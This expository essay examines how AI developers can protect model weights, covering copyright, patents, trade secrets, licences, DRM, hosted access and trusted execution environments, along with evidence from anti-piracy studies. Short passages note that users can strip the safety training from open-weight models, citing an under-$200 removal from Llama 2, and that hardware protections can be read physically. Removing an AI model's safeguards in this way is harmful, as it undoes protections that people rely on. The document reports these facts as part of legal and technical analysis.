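### Are weights an authored work?

Copyright would be the most useful right against a leak because publication doesn't end it. A novel stays in copyright no matter how many pirated copies exist. A court can order an infringer to stop, pay damages and hand over copies for destruction. US copyright law mostly doesn't apply abroad, but nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention, under which each member protects the others' authors. An owner can therefore also sue in other countries under local law.

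All this depends on whether weights qualify for copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that they probably don't. One reason is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI model to instructing a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how the request is carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but the training process, not a person, sets each of the billions of numbers in the weights.

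Their other reason is that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act does not protect procedures, processes or methods of operation, however they are written down. Weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output, so copyright may not cover them even if they have a human author.

A US appeals court held in 1983 that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright even though people can't read it. The same reasoning might seem to cover a model's weights, since anyone who takes them also copies the file bit for bit. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

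A developer could try to claim copyright in the training data instead, as a compilation. But developers mostly don't own the texts they train on. The *Feist* ruling, which left telephone listings free for anyone to copy, also requires a compilation to show at least some creativity, and collecting everything available on the web takes little. A developer could also argue that its model has memorised works it does own, but this would support the copyright owners who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their works. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but other software can usually do the same job.

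The point about authorship seems more open to dispute than the one about function. Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) notes that *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a court refused copyright for an AI-generated work, was unusual because no human contributed to the work. People make many choices when they train a model, and a court might find those choices creative enough to count as authorship. It would still have to explain why the resulting weights were more than functional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, but finds no settled precedent. Developers have claimed copyright anyway, as Meta did in takedown notices after its LLaMA weights leaked.

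Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had a model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures. A rival built the model's architecture and parameters into its own camera app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under the law against unfair competition but denied copyright protection, as National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports. A developer can therefore win without copyright, at least against a competitor, but unfair competition law is less help against a hobbyist who downloads a file and competes with nobody.

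Europe has a separate database right, which protects investment in collecting data even where copyright doesn't apply. *How to protect an AI trained model* (Dreyfus, 2026), published by a French law firm, concludes that a trained model doesn't qualify for this right or for copyright, and recommends relying mainly on secrecy.

### Patents on methods

A patent can end before its 20 years are up if the owner stops paying fees or a court finds that the invention wasn't new. It also applies only in the country that granted it, so an American patent doesn't stop anyone from using the invention in a country where the owner has no patent.

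Patents suit the methods for training and running models better than they suit the weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists patents as protection for eligible systems and methods, and trade secrecy as protection for weights.

A stranger with a leaked copy of a model would infringe a patent on a method of running models whenever he used that method. But he could switch to another method, and the patent owner would have to find out what software he was running at home. A patent on a training method would probably help even less, because the stranger hasn't trained anything. US law forbids importing a product made by a patented process, but an appeals court decided in 2003 that this covers only physical goods, not information.

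### Why publication ends a trade secret

Trade secret law covers almost any kind of information. According to Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024), the information must be valuable because other people don't generally know it, and its holder must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Closed weights fit this definition well. Trade secret protection doesn't require a human author, so the doubts about copyright don't matter. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says secrecy can be particularly effective when a company shares only a model's output.

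Trade secret protection is narrower than a patent's. A company can't use it to stop a rival from independently training a similar model. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that US law also lets people buy a product and work out how it was made. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers training a model on another model's answers.

Trade secret law protects information only while it isn't widely known. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the secret immediately. If a thief publishes them, the result depends on how far they spread. DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs, appeared online in 1999, and the body that licensed the scrambling system sued people who had posted it, including Andrew Bunner. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed an order against him, partly because the program had spread so widely before the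 licensing body sued that it was probably no longer a secret. But the court said that a brief or obscure appearance online doesn't necessarily destroy a secret, so a developer that gets a leaked file removed within hours may still have a trade secret.

Under trade secret law, a stranger who downloads leaked weights can be liable if the weights are still secret and he knows they were stolen. As more people download the weights, they become less secret, and the developer's claim against each new downloader weakens.

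Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, US courts can award damages, order people to stop using a secret and, in extraordinary cases, have officials seize property to stop the secret from spreading. The act covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or did something in the United States that furthered the theft. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola collect damages for radios that the Chinese company Hytera had sold around the world, because Hytera had also promoted them at American trade shows. A court has much less power over someone who has no property or business in a country that will enforce its orders.

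### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

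The files described the computing systems Google uses to train and run AI models. They covered its own TPU chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. News reports of the case don't mention model weights. The files could have helped a rival build a data centre for training models, but they didn't contain a trained model.

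While still at Google, Ding had talks with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document which said that the company had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China.

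In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of either, but upheld the trade secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

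Each trade secret charge carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google's costs of more than $189,000 and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

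Ding's appeal is pending. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at five. Sanctions can make it harder for these entities to do business but can't retrieve copied files.

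The same trade secret law would apply to an employee who took weights. The case shows that prosecutors can win against an insider who leaves evidence, but more than four years passed between the defendant's first upload and his sentence. At the speed calculated earlier, an employee could copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model in an afternoon.

Holding the employee's next company responsible is harder. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. In June she dismissed it again, without letting xAI amend its complaint. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,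 Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports her finding that asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. A developer whose weights end up at a rival would therefore need evidence of what the rival itself did, and most of that evidence would be on the rival's computers.

### Why a licence may not bind a stranger

A contract can restrict the use of information that nobody owns. Matthew Zeidenberg, the student who put ProCD's telephone listings on the web, at first won in court because copyright didn't cover the listings. But ProCD's software came with a licence that banned commercial use, and in 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Zeidenberg had to obey it. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds the whole world, whereas a contract normally affects only the people who make it. He added that the licence wouldn't bind someone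 who found a copy in the street.

A person who finds leaked weights online is in much the same position. People can get even open-weight models without accepting the developer's terms. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image models, ask people to accept a licence before downloading from their official pages. But Henderson and Lemley found Stability AI's models on another site with no terms on the page, and report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

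Suppose Anna accepts a licence that bans military use, downloads a model's weights and posts them elsewhere without the licence. Ben then downloads them and uses them for a weapons project. If Anna broke the licence by removing its terms, the developer can sue her, but Ben never agreed to the licence.

Copyright solves this problem for ordinary open-source software. Ben needs permission to copy the code, and the licence gives it to him only if he follows the terms. Courts have enforced such conditions. If weights have no copyright, Ben doesn't need permission to copy them, so the developer can't threaten to withdraw it.

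The licence is more useful against a large company than against a hobbyist. A cloud provider that takes Large 4's weights from Mistral's official page and sells access without the required agreement could hardly deny knowing the terms, and a court could base damages on the fee it should have paid. When a hobbyist breaks a free model's licence, the developer's loss is much harder to measure.

Licences can contain many other restrictions. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, mentions limits on commercial use, acceptable uses and the training of competing models. But most popular models come with few restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counted 307 permissive licences among the top 500 models, or 61.4%. A developer's terms can also change from one model to the next. *New Tools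 are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) notes that DeepSeek restricted how people could use V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even someone who accepted a licence may not be bound by all of its terms. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy, and a private contract could otherwise take that freedom away.

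Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract. Under Easterbrook's reasoning, it almost never does, because a contract requires an agreement and copyright doesn't. A federal appeals court in New York applied preemption more broadly in 2022. The website Genius had transcribed song lyrics that it didn't own, and accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying.

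In 2024 Judge William Alsup reached a similar result in California for a different reason. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. X didn't own the posts, and Alsup held that enforcing X's terms against hundreds of millions of users would create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress had enacted.

Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to three kinds of term:

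- Bans on training competing models are the most likely to fail. They restrict copying and adaptation, which are copyright's own subject, and they may also break competition law.
- Bans on commercial use have a better chance, because they resemble a demand for payment, and courts usually uphold promises to pay.
- Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people, have the best chance, since they deal with more than copying. Alsup's reasoning could still threaten them.

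Part of this argument is in tension with Henderson and Lemley's view of weights. Preemption applies only to the kinds of material that copyright law covers. If weights are a method of operation, a court could decide that they are not that kind of material, and that copyright law therefore does not preempt contracts about them. An appeals court in Atlanta took this approach to ideas in 2004. Henderson and Lemley consider that decision a mistake and hope other courts will ignore it, but developers could rely on it.

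*Putting GenAI on Notice*, an essay in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, takes a more favourable view of website terms. It argues that when a company's bot copies a site, including the page that forbids copying, the company has notice of the terms and should have to obey them. This rule would help a developer against a rival that automatically collects answers from the developer's model. It wouldn't help against someone who downloads weights from a page with no terms, and it doesn't settle whether copyright law overrides the terms.

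When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued over a breach of its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* also describes these terms as untested in court. The lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the terms are unenforceable, since suing is expensive and AI companies that collect other people's data have little interest in helping to establish that website terms are binding.

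Their case is most convincing for strangers, because it relies only on the ordinary rule that contracts don't bind people who never agreed to them. It is less certain for a company that knowingly accepted a licence, especially in courts that follow Easterbrook. Henderson and Lemley would prefer to ban harmful uses by statute, which would bind Ben as well as Anna. The San Francisco City Attorney has already used public law this way by suing the owners of websites that used open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

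### Breaking technical locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans getting past a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans selling tools for doing so. Courts can award damages and order violators to stop, and breaking a lock for profit can be a crime. But the ban applies only to locks on copyrighted works, so it may not protect encrypted model weights unless the lock also covers something copyrighted, such as the developer's software.

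The files of open-weight models have no lock. Developers train many of these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove this training. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the training counts as a lock, because people can get around it by rephrasing a question, sometimes by accident. In 2024 the Copyright Office also took the position that bypassing such safeguards doesn't violate the ban on breaking digital locks.

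Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, an outsider who breaks into a developer's servers to steal model weights commits a crime whether or not copyright protects them. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they have permission to access. An engineer who works with the weights every day may therefore be able to copy them without violating the act, although he would still be stealing a trade secret. The act also doesn't restrict what other people later do with a stolen file.

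### The five rights in three situations

The table assumes that US law applies. In the first and third situations the developer had kept the weights secret, and in the second it gave the licensee a copy.

| | An employee takes the weights | A licensee breaks the terms | A stranger downloads a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Doubtful, because weights may have no copyright | Doubtful for the same reason | Would bind him despite the leak, but only if weights have copyright |
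| Patent | Little help unless he or a new employer uses a patented method | Helps if he uses a patented method without permission | Helps only if he runs the model by a patented method |
| Trade secret | Strong: prison, damages and an order to stop using the weights | Strong if he promised secrecy, but no help if the weights are public | Possible if he knows about the theft and the weights are still secret |
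| Contract | Strong if he signed a confidentiality agreement | The main claim, though copyright law may override some terms | None, because he agreed to nothing |
| Bans on breaking locks | Strong if he hacked into a system, weak if he had permission to use it | Little help, because he already has the file | None if he broke no lock |

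## Exclusion by technology

The law is weakest against a stranger who already has a copy, so many sellers try to stop people from getting a usable one. They can lock the file before handing it over, or keep the file and sell only what it produces. A newer method is to send the file to a machine designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading it.

### How digital rights management works

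Digital rights management (DRM) combines encryption with software that enforces the seller's conditions. Selling a film this way takes four steps:

1. The seller encrypts the film, which makes it unreadable without a key, a secret number.
2. The buyer downloads the encrypted film and a licence that sets conditions, such as playing it only once or only on three devices.
3. The player software checks the conditions and, if the buyer meets them, gets the key.
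4. The player decrypts the film as it plays, and tries to keep both the key and the decrypted film out of the buyer's reach.

A seller who uses digital rights management (DRM) to protect a film has to hide the decryption key from the customer, even though the customer's device needs it to play the film. Ordinary encryption doesn't have this problem, because the recipient of a message is supposed to be able to decrypt it. With DRM, the customer owns a device that holds both the encrypted film and the key. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the device still needs the key, so the seller can only make the key harder to find.

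The damage from a break depends on how many devices share the same weakness. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues called a system weak if breaking it on one device taught people how to break it on all the others. DVDs had this problem. DeCSS, the unscrambling program in the Bunner case, worked on DVDs in general, and its code spread worldwide on websites and even T-shirts.

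Sellers can limit the damage from broken copy protection by updating the software afterward, or by changing encryption keys often. Satellite broadcasters changed theirs every few seconds, because millions of homes could share a single key. But an update doesn't affect copies that people have already unlocked. US law bans breaking copy protection, but the ban doesn't make the keys harder to find.

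### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from swapping disks with friends to file-sharing programs. (Today it usually means hidden parts of the internet.) They made three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to each other.

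It follows that a lock has to hold on every device, because anyone who gets an unlocked copy can pass it on to people who know nothing about breaking locks. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere". If each of n buyers independently has a chance p of producing an unlocked copy, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If only one buyer in 100,000 can do it and the work sells a million copies, the chance is over 99.99%.

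The quality of the lock may therefore matter less than how easily people can share copies. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a very good lock would be useless if everyone could immediately get any shared file, and that a poor one would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups. They expected most real cases to fall in between.

Biddle and colleagues also thought DRM could reduce sales. An illegally downloaded song has none of the restrictions imposed on paying customers, so stronger DRM makes the legal version less attractive. They concluded that sellers would probably earn more without DRM and should compete with the darknet on price and convenience.

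Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of mostly anonymous people, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. Their reasoning would apply to a developer that sold encrypted model weights to the public, but not to one that kept its weights on its own servers.

The third assumption has held up best. In 2002 most people still used modems that carried 56,000 bits per second. Downloading the full 2.1-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take more than nine years at that speed and less than five hours at 1 gigabit per second.

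The second assumption is true of some people, but it includes no estimate of how many. Biddle and colleagues expected most companies to obey the law. Their first assumption fits the DVD, but it leaves out how long a lock will last before someone breaks it, which matters a great deal for a product that earns most of its money soon after release, such as a computer game.

### How much a few weeks of protection are worth

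Denuvo is a system that publishers add to PC games to prevent copying. William Volckmann, a researcher at UNC, studied 86 games on the online store Steam that used it. The games came out between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

Some games lost their protection within days, while others kept it for months. TechSpot reports that popularity, price and genre didn't predict how quickly a game's protection would fail. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing as roughly random and compare games whose protection had failed with games that still had it. If the groups that break DRM had always started with the most popular games, the effect of piracy would have been hard to separate from that of popularity. Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts.

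| When the protection failed | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks or more | Close to zero |

The first two figures come from Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* and the last from TechSpot. Slashdot reports an average loss of 19%, while heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

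On these figures, a game that would have earned $10 million loses $2 million if its protection fails in the first week, but only $500,000 if the protection lasts six weeks. Delaying the failure therefore saves $1.5 million, even though the protection still fails. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix remove it some months after release.

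Even when protection failed in the first week, games kept about 80% of their revenue. Most of that money must have come from people who paid although free copies were available.

The random timing makes this a better test than a comparison of popular and unpopular games. The sales figures are less certain, because reviews and player counts don't always rise and fall with sales. Since every game in the sample used Denuvo, the study can't show how many people refused to buy a game because of it. Some players complain that Denuvo makes games run worse, and RSM's *Studie* mentions research suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it.

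### What happened when record companies removed their locks

Music provides better evidence of how much digital rights management (DRM) reduces sales. Early legal downloads had DRM that made them hard to move between computers or play on another company's device. In April 2007 the record company EMI announced it would remove DRM from its whole catalogue. The news was so unexpected that many people took it for an April Fool's joke. The other three large record companies, Sony, Universal and Warner, didn't fully follow until April 2009.

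In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) used the two-year gap to compare EMI's albums with similar ones that mostly still had DRM. She used monthly US sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007. Her difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the other three companies' online sales after April 2007 from the change in EMI's. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four companies equally, such as the growth of Apple's iTunes store.

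| Copies sold in the album's first three years | Change in online sales after EMI removed DRM |
|---|---|
| All albums | +10% |
| Over 1 million | No clear change |
| Under 100,000 | +24% |
| Under 25,000 | +30% |

The published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports the same overall figure but a 40% gain for low-selling albums. In the earlier version, Zhang calculated that EMI sold about 816,000 extra albums, worth roughly $8 million at $10 each.

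Her explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it, and then buy more by the same artist. Famous artists gain less from this because people already know their music. She tested the idea on artists who had released albums with both EMI and another company, such as the soul singer Al Green. Their less popular albums at the other company also sold better after EMI removed its DRM. EMI's decision hadn't made those albums more convenient to use, so their higher sales are good evidence that discovery played a part.

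EMI could still have done something else in 2007 that raised its sales. But its album sales showed no clear upward trend before the change, and Barney Wragg, the executive responsible for the decision, told Zhang that EMI had seen an increase of about 10%. The other companies also began selling some music without DRM on Amazon that autumn, which probably made her estimate too low. Her result is much less certain for albums that had sold over a million copies, where the data are consistent with anything from a 32% fall to a 23% rise.

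### When a lock pays for itself

The two studies fit together if a lock both delays copying and puts off some buyers. Suppose a game would earn $10 million if nobody could copy it and everyone accepted the lock. Without a lock, free copies would appear in the first week and revenue would fall to $8 million. With a lock that a share d of buyers refuse to accept, the publisher earns:

- $10 million × (1 − d) if the lock lasts twelve weeks, so it pays as long as d is below 20%.
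- $9.5 million × (1 − d) if it lasts six weeks, so d has to be below about 16%.
- $8 million × (1 − d) if it fails in the first week, so it can't pay.

These limits leave out the publisher's fee for the lock. They also assume that everyone who refuses the lock would otherwise have paid full price.

DRM on music downloads was close to the third case because record companies sold the same songs on CDs, which people could easily copy to their computers. The DRM did little to keep songs off file-sharing networks, but it inconvenienced paying customers. Denuvo, by contrast, usually protects the only version of a game on sale. This difference would explain why copy protection could help one industry and hurt the other, though neither study tests this explanation.

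A delay could also be worth money to a developer that sold encrypted weights, since newer models soon compete with old ones. It would be much less useful to a developer that wanted to keep a model from certain people permanently.

### Keeping the file and selling its answers

Hosted access avoids DRM's basic weakness because the customer's device holds neither the model's weights nor a key to them, so a customer can't get the model by taking the developer's app apart.

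Hosting, where the producer keeps the good on its own servers, works better for goods that process a customer's input than for goods that people simply watch or read. A film studio can't keep the film to itself, because customers' devices have to receive the pictures to show them. Users of an AI model want answers to their own questions, which the producer can send without releasing the model's weights, and every new question requires the weights again.

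Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that after an AI model is released, its host can still monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cancel a customer's access or withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A host that discovers similar tampering with its model can repair its own copy and close the account responsible. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict access to the most capable models, give a fair list of what hosts can do, but the list doesn't show how often hosts notice misuse.

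Hosting an AI model has drawbacks that DRM doesn't. The host has to provide computing power for every answer, whereas a film plays on the customer's own device. Customers also have to trust the host with their data and can lose the service at any time, which is one reason some prefer open weights.

An AI developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers still has to stop employees and intruders from copying them. Rivals can also use the model's answers to train their own models.

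### Running a model on someone else's machine

A developer may need to rent processors from a cloud company to run a model, and a customer such as a hospital may insist on keeping patient records on machines it controls. In either case, the model's weights have to go on a computer that someone else owns.

One option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can make calculations up to 10,000 times slower. Even simple image recognition can take minutes, so running a large language model this way isn't practical.

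A trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed processor in Stephenson and colleagues' proposal for selling ideas, is much faster because it decrypts the weights inside the hardware:

1. The machine starts in a sealed mode, and the hardware measures the software that it loads.
2. The hardware signs the measurement in a way that the developer can trace back to the chip's manufacturer. This is called attestation.
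3. The developer checks that the machine has genuine hardware and is running the agreed software, and only then sends the key to the weights.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, uses them and sends out the answers.

As with DRM, the file and the key are both on someone else's device, but here the chip hides the key, which should make it much harder to find than one hidden by ordinary software. The developer still has to trust the manufacturer, and attestation doesn't help if the agreed software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

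Large models were a problem for the first graphics processors with this feature. Chrapek and colleagues found that sealing one of Nvidia's H100 processors reduced its output by only 4–8%. But a single H100 could hold a model of only about 30 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has 35 times as many. The H100 also didn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other graphics processors, so data sent between them had to take a slower route through the machine's main processor.

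Ordinary processors had stronger protection because they encrypted their memory and the links between them. But a model with 70 billion parameters did not fit in the memory attached to one of the tested processors. Running it on two sealed processors was too slow to meet the researchers' target of one word every 200 milliseconds, roughly human reading speed.

Nvidia's next generation of processors, Blackwell, encrypts the links between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off, using a machine with eight B200 processors.

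| Task | Output lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests with a 229-billion-parameter model on four processors | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight processors | About 3% |
| The same model on eight processors, with short answers | About 14% |
| One processor with unsuitable software settings | 35–39% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight processors | 10–13% |

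The protection barely affects the calculations themselves. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data and commands as they move between processors. Each command sent to a graphics processor took about 16 microseconds with the protection, compared with 3.5 without it. In a test where every step needed 181 commands, the protection made a step 2.4 times slower when the commands were sent one by one, but only about 4% slower when they were combined into one package. Badly configured software can therefore make the protection seem much slower than it has to be.

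Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in low figures. Still, their comparison changed only the protection settings, and they published the bad results along with the good ones.

By Asad and Grunseid's figures, each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight has about 1,460. The 8-bit version of Mistral's Large 4, at 1,115 gigabytes, would fit on one such machine, but the full 2.1-terabyte version would need at least two. Blackwell's protection is less practical across several machines because it blocks the usual fast transfers between a graphics processor and the network. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows a model down. Their largest model had 397 billion parameters, and they trained on only eight processors, while Mistral used 3,800 to train Large 4. A new standard called TDISP should allow fast transfers inside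 the protected area, but their equipment didn't yet support it.

They also didn't test whether the protection keeps secrets. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers read data that the hardware was supposed to protect. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan a fix because it doesn't promise that its technology will resist physical attacks. Intel likewise says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection doesn't cover such attacks. This is a serious gap when the developer distrusts the owner of the building where the servers are kept. Trusted execution environments offer more protection against a cloud company's administrators working remotely, or against hackers who have taken over the rest of the machine.

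### Comparing the three methods

| | What the outsider holds | What has to stay secret | What one failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | The encrypted file, and a device with the key in it | The key, in every customer's device | An unlocked copy that anyone can share, and perhaps a way to unlock everything else under the same system |
| Hosted access | Answers, and a password | The weights, on the host's servers | A stolen password gives access until the host cancels it, but stolen weights are a permanent loss |
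| Trusted execution environment | A machine with the encrypted weights, and the key sealed inside it | The key and the decrypted weights, in every machine that runs the model | A readable copy of the weights, and perhaps a way into other machines with the same chip |

The risk of a leak also rises with the number of outsiders. If each one had the same one-in-100,000 chance of getting a readable copy, a film sold to a million people would almost certainly leak, while a model running in ten outside data centres would have about a 0.01% chance of leaking. But a data centre's owner has far more skill and equipment than a typical film buyer, and much more to gain from a frontier model.

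Developers can also host a model in trusted execution environments rented from a cloud company and sell only the model's answers. Customers never hold the weights in any form, and the cloud company holds only an encrypted copy unless someone breaks the hardware's protection.

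## Enforcement against digital piracy and its measured effects

Someone usually breaks the copy protection on films and songs, and unlocked copies then spread to people who didn't break it themselves. Copyright still forbids this, so governments, record companies and film studios have tried to enforce it through campaigns that threaten downloaders or that close or block the sites they use. Economists have measured the effects of several of these campaigns by comparing the people or countries most affected with others.

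### The choice between a legal and an illegal copy

A person who wants a film can buy it, download it illegally or go without. Buying it costs the price p, plus some trouble h. An illegal copy is free, but the person has to find a site, learn to use it and risk downloading malware. Let s be the cost of all this at the easiest illegal site the person can find, q the chance of punishment and F the cost of being punished. The illegal copy is the better deal when

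s + qF < p + h.

Threatening users raises q, or at least what people believe it to be. Closing a site raises s, but only to the trouble of using the next-easiest site. If using the first site is $2 worth of trouble and using the second is $3 worth, closing the first raises s by only $1.

Less piracy doesn't always mean more sales. Suppose a legal copy of a film costs $11, including the inconvenience of buying it, and two viewers value the film at $14 and $6. If enforcement stops both from pirating it, only the viewer who values it at $14 will buy a copy.

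| Total cost of an illegal copy | Viewer who values the film at $14 | Viewer who values it at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Copies | Copies |
| $8 | Copies | Goes without |
| $13 | Buys | Goes without |

Suppose two people pirate a film, and enforcement raises the cost of piracy from $3 to $8. If one of them stops copying but doesn't buy the film, copying halves without any increase in sales, and that person loses a film that would have cost the studio nothing to supply. For this reason, Danaher and Smith (2014) argue in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that action against pirate sites can be worthwhile only if it increases sales.

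### Threatening users in France and Sweden

In 2009 France passed a law, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it, which punished repeated piracy in stages. An internet subscriber got a warning by email for the first offence and by registered post for the second. After a third offence within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the subscriber's account for up to a month.

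*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011, using figures from the four largest record companies. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, then rose above it and stayed above it. Over the next two years, they were 22–25% higher than they would have been if they had kept following that trend. For single songs, that meant about 491,000 sales a week instead of 401,000.

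Sales began to rise when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. The law did not take effect until October 2009, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and the agency had sent no third notices by the end of the study. If HADOPI caused the increase, people were responding to news of a threat rather than to punishment.

Something else could have raised French sales that spring. To check, Danaher and colleagues compared sales across genres with different levels of piracy. Sales of rap and hip-hop, the most pirated, rose 30%, compared with 17% for rock and pop and 7% for classical, jazz, folk and Christian music. A general promotion of iTunes probably wouldn't have produced this pattern. But the estimates for individual genres are imprecise, and the differences between them could be due to chance. A surge in iPhone sales is a less likely explanation,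 since ownership of Apple devices grew about as much in France as it did on average in the other countries.

The gain was also small compared with the whole music market. In 2011, about 80% of French music sales were still physical. If all digital sales had risen as much as iTunes sales and CD sales hadn't changed, total music sales would have been only about 4% higher. Danaher and colleagues put the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year, including an estimate for independent labels, while press reports put the cost of running the agency at about €12 million. Danaher and colleagues didn't measure benefits to film or other music sellers, so these figures don't show whether the law was worth its cost.

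Sweden's anti-piracy law, IPRED, had short-lived effects. From April 2009, it allowed copyright owners to request the personal details of people they suspected of illegal sharing, as TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) explains. Swedish internet traffic dropped noticeably within a day. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) used Norway and Finland for comparison and found that the law cut traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, which they thought was probably due to weak enforcement.

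Total internet traffic is only a rough measure of piracy, because it includes everything else people do online. But the simultaneous rise in sales makes it more likely that many people did stop sharing music. Once they saw that few people were getting caught, they had little reason not to start again, which in the model means that q had returned to its old level.

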